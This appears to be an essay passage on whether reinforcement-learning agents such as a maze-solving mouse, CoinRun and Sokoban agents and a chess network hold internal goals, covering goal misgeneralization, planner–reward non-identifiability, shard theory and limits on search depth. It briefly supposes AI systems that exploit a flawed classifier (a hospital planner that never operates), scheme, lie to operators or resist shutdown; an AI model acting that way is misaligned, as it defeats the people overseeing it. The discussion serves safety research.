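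Research on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, shows what stronger evidence would look like. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an agent that forms plans in its internal representations. The researchers read these plans with probes, and altering the plans changed the agent's behaviour. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel, and it benefited from extra computing time before acting. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found channels in a Sokoban network that store future moves, such as the direction a box will go from a given square. They also found weights that encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. The networks in both studies carry information from one step to the next, so the results don't show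 that the feedforward maze network does anything similar.

The evidence best supports the account based on target representations, but only for the cheese. The edits influenced the mouse from its starting square and often led it through the maze to the chosen area, but they often failed for areas far from the corner route. This result falls between full control, which would have been very strong evidence of a target, and an effect only at close range, which would have suggested a heuristic. It seems that the channels carry a target's location and that this target sometimes steers the mouse.

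Later work adds little evidence that the cheese acts as a goal inside the agent. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a maze agent with a modified architecture that makes its weights easier to analyse. They then trained linear probes to detect whether cheese was at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. The probes were almost perfect on the outputs of most of the main convolutional stages, but also on the first layer, which has barely processed the image. Their accuracy therefore shows that the information is available, not that it acts as a goal.

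No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have looked inside the maze network that Mini and colleagues examined. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* addresses a related question, but it uses agents' training history and behaviour to predict where they will go. For CoinRun, Mini and colleagues mention earlier work by Hilton and colleagues, who blinded a network to particular objects in the game by making small edits to it. Those edits also change what the agent perceives, and they don't show whether a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin represents the end of the level.

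If having a goal requires representing a target, the maze network probably has the goal of reaching the cheese, at least in some mazes. Nobody has shown that it has the goal of reaching the corner, even though its tendency to go there made it an example of goal misgeneralization. A defender of this account can say that the corner is a goal whose representation nobody has found, or that the mouse pursues the cheese when something activates its representation of the cheese and otherwise follows a learned rule that usually takes it to the top right. The second description is somewhat more likely because the network has direction channels and subtracting a vector failed to weaken its tendency to go to the corner, but the experiments so far don't rule out the first.

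## Whether a policy divides into a goal and a capability

People often summarize the coin experiment by saying that the agent's capabilities generalized but its goal did not. This assumes that the agent has a goal and a capability for pursuing goals, and that either could change without the other. In CoinRun, the capability would be whatever gets the character over pits and past monsters, and the goal would be whatever keeps it going right. But if the agent follows the rule "press right, and jump at obstacles", it is hard to say which part of the rule is the goal.

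### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the assumption precisely. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, but their framework fits any policy π:

π = p(R).

Here R is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy if p(R) is that policy. The claim that the capabilities generalized but the goal did not means that p still works well in the test levels, while R rewards reaching the right-hand end more than reaching the coin.

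The equation also describes agents that nobody has trained, because the planner p returns a policy for every reward. Giving p a different reward should produce an agent that pursues something else just as skillfully. Keeping R and improving p should produce an agent that is better at getting to the right-hand end. People who worry about a more capable agent with the same wrong goal are imagining this second kind of change.

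Take a mouse at a fork, with the cheese on the left and the corner on the right. It has two possible actions, and it goes right. Suppose its reward is either "cheese", which gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, or "corner", which does the reverse. A rational planner chooses the action with the higher reward, an anti-rational planner chooses the one with the lower reward, and an indifferent planner goes right whatever the reward is:

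| Planner | If the reward is "cheese" | If the reward is "corner" |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | left | right |
| Anti-rational | right | left |
| Indifferent | right | right |

Four of the eight possible pairs of planner and reward predict the mouse's move correctly. The mouse might want the corner and be good at getting what it wants, want the cheese and be reliably bad at getting it, or go to the corner whichever reward it has, which accounts for two pairs. The remaining planner always goes left, so it predicts the wrong move with either reward. Each reward appears in two of the four correct pairs, so an observer who started with no preference among the pairs learns nothing from the move about what the mouse wants.

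The anti-rational mouse that wants the cheese is an agent whose goal generalized but whose capability did not. It wants what it was trained to get, and its planning fails when the cheese is somewhere new. This is the opposite of the usual diagnosis, yet it fits the same moves. (Butlin's account comes close to it, since it most naturally implies that the mouse is failing to achieve its goal of reaching the cheese.)

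Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. The earlier argument that every policy is optimal for something assumed a rational agent and gave it a strange reward, whereas this theorem allows an ordinary reward because the planner need not be rational. More observation would not single out one planner and reward, since the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

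This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper can carry the mouse to either side of the fork, and takes it left with probability q. The expected loss is 1 − q if the mouse wants the cheese and q if it wants the corner, so it is at least 1/2 for one of the two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem: whatever the helper does, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

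### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people would reject the self-defeating mouse because a mouse that wants the corner and goes there is a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair is not enough. Their argument uses three "degenerate" pairs, which anyone can construct from a policy without understanding the agent:

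- an indifferent planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the greedy planner's reward function

A program that outputs any compatible pair can be extended to output the policy by applying the pair's planner to its reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

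Suppose the shortest exact description of a mouse is "find the route to the top right corner and take the next step". The sensible pair consists of a route-finding planner and a reward for reaching the corner. The degenerate pair with the indifferent planner puts both the route-finder and the corner inside the planner and sets the reward to zero. The two programs are almost identical, but only the first attributes a goal to the mouse.

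The sensible pair also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that produces, for any reward R, the policy that p produces for −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the description needs only two extra minus signs. Under this description, the mouse hates the corner but goes there because it always does what is worst by its own standards.

How much the two extra minus signs count against the mirror image depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so if the minus signs take ten bits, the odds against the mirror image are about a thousand to one. But switching languages can change the difference between two programs' lengths by any constant. Armstrong and Mindermann require the language to be "reasonable", meaning that simple operations such as negation have short programs, and they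 treat pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by only a small constant. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

They also argue that the sensible pair of planner and reward for a human is probably much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it is weaker because human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated planner and reward could still be the shortest way to produce it.

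The same difficulty arises with the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, though it is much simpler than a person. The mouse seemed drawn to cheese that looked close, even if the walk was long. A mistake in its planning or a preference for such cheese could produce the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. For the mouse, the natural assumption is that a network this good at getting around walls isn't systematically acting against its own goal. This assumption seems very reasonable, but the mouse's success in training doesn't support it, because the mirror-image mouse would have earned the same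 reward.

### A split inside the network

One can always describe a policy as a planner applied to a reward, but whether the network has separate parts for the two is an empirical question. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes a passage in which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes the idea of a "goal slot" that is cleanly separable from a "goal-achieving engine". If someone changed the goal in the slot, the engine would immediately and smoothly start pursuing the new one.

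A look-up table of moves to the corner has no such parts, even though "plans a route to the corner" describes its behaviour perfectly. A network with a slot and an engine should differ from the table in several ways:

- One edit to the slot should redirect the agent in every maze, to any square that it can physically reach.
- The agent should be as skilled at reaching the new destination as it was at reaching the old one.
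- Damage to the engine should make the agent worse at reaching every destination without changing where it tries to go.

The maze experiments give the first two predictions some support. Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their single-activation edit on one maze, and the same strength often redirected the mouse in other mazes. The mouse also kept moving coherently when they added or subtracted whole activation vectors, which surprised them because the network had never been trained to handle such changes. The later layers can evidently use a location that an experimenter supplies.

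But the edits gave only partial control, especially in larger mazes, and more parts of the network seem to track the cheese than the team edited. This redundancy isn't a serious problem for the idea of a slot, because a network could store one goal in several places. A fair test would then have to change every copy.

The pattern of failures is a bigger problem for a clean division between goal and capability. A separate capability would treat every goal location alike, but the mouse followed an edited goal location more readily when it was near its usual route to the top right, and the same was true of real cheese. So whatever responds to the goal location also seems to be biased towards some destinations.

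One possible reason is that the mouse's skill is less general than it looks. The mouse always starts in the bottom left and found all its training cheese near the top right, so it never needed to learn to reach the bottom right. Its skill clearly generalized to mazes with new walls, but it is much less clear that it generalized to new destinations.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will usually produce a goal slot. They raise the issue while rebutting an argument that future AI systems will probably scheme against people. They use "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, so that a system's behaviour follows from its goal. They favour "goal reductionism", on which talk of goals is just a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI system learns many contextual heuristics, which people may choose to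 summarize as a goal.

Goal reductionism is close to instrumentalism, but it adds an empirical claim. A goal reductionist, as Belrose and Pope describe the view, expects to find only heuristics inside the system. An instrumentalist can say that the mouse wants the corner without taking a position on whether the network contains a goal slot.

One of their arguments is that slots are inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that full separation requires a system to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but might be relevant to another, and to give up shortcuts that work only for the current goal. This fits the maze network well, since training did not require it to learn routes to distant parts of the maze. But training a whole network for one task does not rule out separate parts, just as animals evolved separate organs without a plan for them. How inefficient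 a slot is also depends on the training. If the cheese can be anywhere, a general route-finder is useful in every maze.

Another argument is that a system with an explicit inner objective may still not behave as if it were pursuing it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. If the model proposes very many plans, they expect the system to find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

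This is a good argument against assuming that the label on an inner objective describes what the system does. But the hospital system does have a slot. If an engineer replaced the classifier with one that estimated recovery time, the rest of the system would choose plans by the new estimate without retraining. A mechanical split can therefore exist even when the contents of the slot are a poor guide to behaviour.

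In a footnote, Belrose and Pope also argue that goals must depend on behaviour. They say that if an agent's goal could change without changing what it would do in any possible scenario, the change would have no practical consequences. They accept that this argument for goal reductionism isn't conclusive, because someone could still identify goals directly with brain states.

The argument is weak where two mice move alike but choose their moves differently. One mouse might plan a route to a destination stored in a slot, while another looks up its moves to the same square in a table. They make the same moves in every maze the table covers, but the first, like the R-Max mouse, is much easier to redirect. This difference matters in practice, even if no maze reveals it. Edits to the network could also count as scenarios, but then the behaviour that determines the goal would include responses to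 internal changes, and most of the disagreement with internal accounts would disappear.

Belrose later called the discussion of goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meaning that the essay's main case doesn't depend on it.

A reader commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay cites CoinRun agents that learned to go for the coin when a few percent of their training levels were randomized, although astronomically many stranger rules would have fitted those levels equally well. Randomizing those levels changed the agents' destination but not their skill at jumping and dodging. This result comes from comparing separately trained networks, so it is no evidence that destination and skill are separate inside any one of them.

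### Many influences instead of one goal

Shard theory, developed by Pope and Turner, is a more detailed version of the idea that an agent's behaviour comes from many influences that depend on context. It holds that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. These computations gradually form "shards", each of which becomes active in certain situations and makes certain actions more likely. A shard can be about an outcome, such as getting the cheese, so it can be more than a reflex. The agent's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly each affects its actions.

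A mouse at the fork might have one shard that pushes left towards the cheese with strength L and another that pushes right towards the corner with strength 1.5. If the network turns these pushes into probabilities in the standard way, the mouse goes left with probability

1 / (1 + e^(1.5 − L)).

The probability of going for the cheese is 0.62 if the cheese looks close and L is 2, 0.27 if it looks far away and L is 0.5, and 0.18 if there is no push towards the cheese. The same weights can therefore produce a mouse that usually goes for the cheese in one maze and usually ignores it in another, as Mini and colleagues observed. They suggested that policy networks in general may also pursue different goals in different contexts.

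A rational mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner would also go for the cheese more often when it was close, but it would judge closeness by the number of steps. A shard can respond to anything that went along with reward in training, including how near the cheese looks on the screen. The mouse does seem to be drawn to cheese that looks close, which is evidence for the shard picture, though only weak evidence.

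Shard theory explains partial and redundant control better than a single slot does, because editing one channel changes one influence, which others can outweigh. But shard theory is also easier to fit to any result, since someone can always propose another shard. To be informative, it has to specify which situations activate each shard, and the same shards with the same strengths should predict the mouse's choices in new mazes.

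### Policies with a separate goal input

Engineers can also build the split in from the start. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as well as an observation s, and returns probabilities for each action:

π(action | s, g).

A designer could train a maze agent this way by choosing a target square for each episode, giving the network the square's coordinates and rewarding it only for reaching that square. After training, a user can change the destination by entering different coordinates, without changing the weights. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the trained network is itself a planner, at least for the goals that its input can encode.

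Giving a policy a goal input does not guarantee that it has a general ability to reach goals. For a maze with 31 open squares, a table of 930 moves is enough to cover every pair of starting square and goal. The table gives a correct move for each pair, but it can't handle a new goal until someone adds more entries. A network may also ignore the goal input. If the target was always the top right corner in training, the input carried no information and the network didn't need to use it. EVOKE's pairs of goals test for this failure.

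In some respects the original maze agents already had a goal input, because the picture of the cheese showed which square brought a reward. This input never varied for the agent whose cheese was always in the corner, so that agent could succeed without using it. The cheese's position did vary within the 5×5 region for Mini and colleagues' agent, which learned to respond to it, though less reliably when the cheese was further away.

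When the mouse ignores distant cheese, an observer can therefore say either that it has the wrong goal or that it lacks the capability to use goal inputs outside the range it saw in training. If a system divided cleanly into a goal and a capability, the first description would suggest changing the goal and the second would suggest improving the capability. For the maze agents, both descriptions suggest training with cheese in more places.

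### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest another way to distinguish goals from habits. They argue that goals can combine, both with new knowledge and with other goals, and that acting on the combination is different from combining the old behaviours. (They also take goals to be connected to behaviour by a principle of rationality, which excludes the anti-rational mouse by assumption.)

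Psychologists test whether a goal combines with new knowledge by making a rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, they call the behaviour a habit. Langosco and colleagues ran a very similar test by moving the cheese, and their mouse kept going to the old place. Psychologists might well have called this a habit, but the machine-learning researchers called it an unintended goal. The test counts against the goal of reaching the cheese, but it can't exclude the goal of reaching the corner. Excluding that goal would require the mouse to learn that the corner was no longer worth reaching, which a policy with no memory and fixed weights can't do.

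To show what happens when two goals combine, Abel and Ho describe a rat with a big cheese ahead of it. In one situation the rat also wants a small blue cheese, and in another it wants a small pink cheese instead. Suppose the rat starts at (0, 0), the big cheese is at (4, 0), the blue cheese is at (2, 1) and the pink cheese is at (2, −1). The best path passes through the blue cheese for the first goal and the pink cheese for the second. The average of these two paths is a straight line to the big cheese, which misses both small ones. A rat that wanted all three would visit both small cheeses before the big one, walking about 6.5 units instead of 4.

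One test for a split between goal and capability inside a network is to try setting its goal to "both small cheeses, then the big one". A network with a separate planner would plan the longer route. A network that only added up pushes towards each cheese could walk straight between the small ones, because their sideways pushes would cancel. Because the maze network has no memory of where it has been, the experimenter would have to mark two targets in its cheese channels and erase each mark when the mouse reached it.

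Abel and Ho also mention the Boolean algebra that Tasse and colleagues developed for combining goals with "and", "or" and "not". The vectors that Mini and colleagues added and subtracted behave a little like this. Subtracting the cheese vector works much like "not the cheese", because it removes the policy's attraction to the cheese. But subtracting the top-right vector does not work like "not the corner", and no one has found an edit that removes the policy's attraction to the corner.

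## How much search fits in one feedforward pass

Testing a network with combined goals makes sense only if it might contain a planner, and a network as small as the maze policy may be too small to contain one. If goals require search, a policy that can't search has no goal, even if its detours look purposeful. Nobody has found search inside the maze or CoinRun networks, but we can partly calculate how much they could do in principle.

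### Depth and dependent steps

A feedforward network computes its layers in order, because each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The units within a layer can all compute at the same time. Width therefore limits how many things the network can compute at once, while depth limits how many steps it can compute in sequence when each step depends on the result of the one before.

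Suppose an agent has four actions and considers every sequence of three. There are 4³, or 64, such sequences, and a wide enough network can evaluate them in parallel. But where each action leads depends on where the previous one led, so evaluating a sequence takes three steps, one after another. If the sequences are ten actions long, there are about a million of them, and evaluating each one takes ten steps.

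The maze and CoinRun networks have 15 convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers that produce the action probabilities. A convolution computes, at each position on a grid, a weighted sum of the values in a small window around it, using the same weights everywhere. The design comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on tasks that included navigating mazes. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent parts, so their policies compute every move from scratch in a single pass.

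### Spreading out from the cheese

Breadth-first search is a standard way to find the shortest route through a maze. It labels the cheese's square 0. In the first round it labels the open neighbours of that square 1, in the second round it labels their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on. Here are the labels for a small maze with the mouse in the bottom left corner:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
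| **1** | 16 | wall | 2 | 1 | 0 (cheese) |
| **2** | 15 | wall | 3 | wall | wall |
| **3** | 14 | wall | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **4** | 13 | wall | wall | wall | 7 |
| **5** | 12 (mouse) | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The mouse can go up, into a dead end, or right, towards the cheese. After ten rounds neither neighbouring square has a label, so there is still no basis for choosing. The eleventh round labels the square on the right.

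Value iteration does the same thing with rewards instead of distances. It starts with a value of 0 for every square and repeatedly updates them all:

V_new(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV_old(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in square s, s′ is the square it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. With 10 points for the cheese and γ at 0.9, as in the DQN example, the values spread back from the cheese by one square per round. After 11 rounds the square to the mouse's right is worth about 3.5, while the one above the mouse is still worth 0. (Two more rounds raise the value of the square above to 2.8, so right remains the better choice.)

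Both methods suit convolutions because each round applies the same rule to every square, using only that square and its neighbours. A convolutional layer can do at most one round, so 11 rounds would fit into 15 layers.

Mini and colleagues studied mazes on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, although some mazes fill only part of it. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. In a full-sized maze, it needs at least 48 steps to reach the top right corner and at least 40 to reach the nearest square of the 5×5 region that held the cheese during training. The longest route could pass through all 337 open squares and take 336 steps.

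The network also has three pooling layers, which shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. These bring the number of layers that can pass information between neighbouring positions to 18. If labels spread from the mouse and the cheese at the same time, 18 rounds would cover a route of 36 steps, which is still less than 40. So the network can't search a full-sized maze exactly by spreading labels one square per layer.

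### What the last convolution can take in

It is a separate question whether the network can take in the whole maze. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, calculated it for the standard IMPALA network. A layer whose window is k positions wide widens the receptive field by

(k − 1) × spacing,

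where the spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring grid positions in the layer's input. Every window in this network is three positions wide. The first convolution therefore widens the field from one pixel to three. The pooling layer after it widens the field to five and doubles the spacing to 2, and four more convolutions add 4 pixels each, which makes 21. In the second block, a convolution and a pooling layer bring the field to 29 pixels and the spacing to 4, and the next two convolutions add 8 pixels each.

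The result is 45 pixels at the layer where Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels. The spacing of 4 pixels agrees with the 16-by-16 grid they described, since the image is 64 pixels wide. A maze square is 64/25, or 2.56, pixels wide, so we can also express the receptive field in squares:

| Point in the network | Convolutions so far | Spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) | Receptive field (maze squares) |
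|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 5 | 2 | 21 | 8 |
| Cheese-tracking layer | 8 | 4 | 45 | 18 |
| End of second block | 10 | 4 | 61 | 24 |
| Last convolution | 15 | 8 | 141 | 55 |

A unit in the cheese-tracking layer can respond to things up to 22 pixels, or about nine squares, away in each direction. If the mouse is further than that from the cheese, the remaining seven convolutions and the fully connected layers have to relate the two.

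At the last convolution, the receptive field is about 220 percent of the width of the image, though much of it falls outside the image. A unit at the edge can respond to things up to 70 pixels away, and the opposite edge is about 63 pixels away, so the field only just covers the maze from every position. The agent can therefore take in the whole maze before it moves, but it may not be able to work out a long route through it. Trumpp and colleagues also tried five-by-five windows, which expanded the receptive field to 281 pixels, and the agents did worse at the usual image size.

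Counting one square per layer is a little too simple, because each position in the last block covers a patch of about three by three maze squares. If the channels at that position encoded which of the patch's openings connect to each other, a single layer could carry a label across the whole patch. But only four convolutions operate at that spacing, and a winding route may leave a patch and come back to it several times.

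The network may not use all 15 layers, because IMPALA's residual connections let information bypass pairs of convolutions. Trumpp and colleagues found many inactive units in the first block's four convolutions that can be bypassed, and concluded that the block passes on its input almost unchanged. The effect may be weaker in the maze agent's network, since they tested somewhat narrower networks and the effect grew with image size.

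### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory has a more general version of the depth argument. It applies to families of circuits, one for each input size, whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. If the gates compute AND, OR and NOT, such circuits provably can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They also can't decide whether two squares of an arbitrary maze are connected, because that is at least as hard as evaluating a logical formula, and checking for an odd number of ones is a special case of evaluating a formula.

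A unit in a neural network is more powerful than these gates because it can compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can easily compute whether the number of ones in their input is odd. Most theorists believe, though no one has proved, that these circuits can't evaluate arbitrary formulas. If that is true, they can't solve arbitrary mazes either.

The agents' mazes have no loops and all their squares are connected, so testing whether two squares are connected is trivial. But choosing a move is a similar problem. If you walled up the mouse's square, only one of its neighbours would still be connected to the cheese, and the mouse should move to that one. Extending the theorem to these restricted mazes would take a further argument.

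Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough for mazes of every size, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. We can conclude very little from this about a 25 by 25 grid. For any single size, a shallow circuit with a gate for every possible maze can look up the answer. There are more than 10^70 full-sized mazes, so nobody could build this circuit, but the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller shallow one.

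Some exact methods need far fewer rounds than breadth-first search. One records which pairs of squares are within one step of each other, then combines these records to find the pairs within two steps, then four, then eight. Nine doublings cover 512 steps, which is more than the longest possible route. The maze network is a poor fit for this method because of its width and wiring, not its depth. The 337 squares make more than 56,000 pairs, but the cheese-tracking layer has only 32,768 activations, and the network's convolutions link only nearby positions.

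### Getting by with less

An agent may also not need to trace the route at all. In a maze without loops, one can repeatedly fill in every square that has just one open neighbour, except the mouse's and the cheese's, until only the route between them is left. The number of rounds depends on the depth of the dead ends, not the distance to the cheese. In the small maze above, the mouse has only one way to go after four rounds, seven fewer than breadth-first search needs. A network that could fill in short dead ends would choose correctly at many junctions, however long the route.

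Filling in dead ends works on the whole maze in parallel and doesn't generate or compare plans. So even an exact method for solving a maze can fail to count as search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Training can also teach the network to approximate the results of a search without searching. The network might learn that a corridor leading up and to the right is usually a good choice, unless it visibly ends nearby. The fully connected layers have enough weights to encode many rules about particular parts of the screen. If the last block has 128 channels, like the second, and the first fully connected layer has the usual 256 outputs, that layer alone has about 2.1 million weights, more than half of the network's total.

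We expect an approximation of this kind to make most of its mistakes where a long, winding branch is the right one. An experimenter could test this by sorting mazes by dead-end depth and route length. If the mouse's errors increased sharply with dead-end depth, but not with route length when dead-end depth was held constant, this would suggest something like dead-end filling. Trim and Grayston's traces of the mouse's position, which spread along the corridors in an early layer, are compatible with a few rounds of labelling, but an early layer can't show how far the spreading continues in later layers.

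### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is good evidence that a different feedforward network with 15 layers, the one in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, does look ahead. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without that search, so it chose each move in a single pass. It still reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

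Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve and a smaller version of the network could not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and at least one more move by the player. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, which made it more likely that they were testing look-ahead and not some simple rule about the pieces.

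In one of the later layers, replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Those 61 exclude the square where the first move lands and the altered square.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy from the activations before the first move was made, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with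 random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in positions chosen to require it, but not yet of search, because the team studied one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

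So a single pass through 15 layers can contain look-ahead, but there are several reasons why Leela might look ahead and the maze network might not. Leela has 109 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the maze network. It is a transformer, so one layer can carry information between any two squares of the board, whereas a convolution passes it only between neighbours. Leela was also trained to imitate an explicit search, using targets based on how often a search program explored each move, while the maze network learned only from reward.

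Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its playing strength was about 990 Elo after six layers, 1,117 after twelve and 2,268 after all fifteen, so the last three layers greatly improve its choice of moves. However, the researchers also found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the move was right at an intermediate layer but wrong in the final output.

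Using the methods of Jenner and colleagues, they found that the look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves and overrode its result. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Inferring a network's goal from a search inside it therefore also requires showing that the search controls what the network does.

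### Plans that grow between moves

Fairly small convolutional networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing game, can plan further than their depth would seem to allow. Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019. It has three convolutional layers that run three times per move, which makes nine layers in sequence. The maze network has more layers, but the Sokoban network keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue where it stopped.

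In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. They trained a probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe was over 90 percent accurate for moves up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to change the probe's prediction redirected the box in 49 percent of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't leave a box obviously stuck.

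Showing the network the first screen for six extra steps before letting it move raised its success rate by 4.7 percent and made the plan that the probe could read longer and more accurate. The network sometimes walks in a circle before doing anything irreversible, which it seems to have learned as a way to gain time. Its plan changes 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times.

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism, which closely resembles the spreading labels in the small maze. The network starts short paths at the boxes and targets, and its weights extend them one square at a time from both ends. Each path continues straight when it can and turns when it can't. A path that runs into an obstacle acquires negative values, which travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can form. Where two paths conflict,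 the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

They also tested how much the network depends on what it carries over from earlier moves. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths, while letting the network recompute them from the current screen, reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 percent. Part of the difference comes from the number of channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 percent. The maze policy has no stored values from earlier moves, so it always has to work from the current screen alone.

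It isn't clear that even this network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024 they found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how much work a standard search program needed on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan and doesn't search. The competition between paths that was found later is closer to a choice between plans, but a stronger activation isn't necessarily an estimate of a better outcome.

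They also report a causal plan representation in a ResNet they trained for comparison, which has no recurrent layers. If they are right, a network doesn't need memory to have a plan, although memory clearly helps it build a long one.

A feedforward policy can spread its work over time only by changing what is on the screen. Each good move brings the mouse closer to its destination and leaves a shorter problem for the next pass. But if the mouse enters a dead end and returns to the junction, the screen is the same as before, and so are the probabilities of its actions. If it chooses the wrong branch with a probability of 0.8, it will need five attempts on average to choose the right one, and if it always takes its most probable action, it will never get out. Acting step by step therefore can't replace memory, but it does make short look-ahead more useful, because the mouse can look a few squares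 ahead again after every move.

### Landing safely in CoinRun

The limits on depth matter much less for CoinRun, because the end of the level is always to the right and the agent doesn't have to find a route to it.

Dodging obstacles, by contrast, could involve a real search with an objective. The agent could predict where the character would land after each possible action, discard the actions that kill it, and choose the one that gets it furthest to the right. This would easily fit into 15 layers because it compares only a few actions over a short distance. But a heuristic such as "jump when a pit is this many pixels away" could produce nearly the same jumps. The heuristic is perhaps more likely, because accurate predictions depend on how fast the character and the monsters are moving, and Langosco and colleagues gave the policy only a single frame, which doesn't show speed directly.

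The levels may not require much look-ahead, since a crude script by Armstrong and colleagues that used no screen input collected the coin almost as often as their trained agent.

If someone found a short search for safe landings inside the CoinRun network, the agent would count as a small mesa-optimizer, with an objective something like "stay alive and get further right". But reaching the end of the level would still not be its goal. In a level where the only way forward starts with a long detour to the left, an agent that planned a route to the end would take the detour, while one that only compared the next few landings would keep jumping at whatever blocked its way.

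## Whether the danger depends on real internal goals

Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both used their small agents to illustrate how a powerful system could go badly wrong, although an agent that keeps jumping at a wall because it can't plan a detour doesn't look very dangerous itself. Neither team claimed to have found a goal inside its agents. A policy can do a lot of harm without an internal goal, but it is harder to see why such a policy would lie to its operators or resist being switched off.

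### Harm without an inner goal

If a policy reliably steers into bad states, those states are just as bad whether a planner, a look-up table or a set of contextual heuristics did the steering. Langosco and colleagues rate a capable agent with the wrong goal as more dangerous than an incompetent one, without assuming any particular mechanism.

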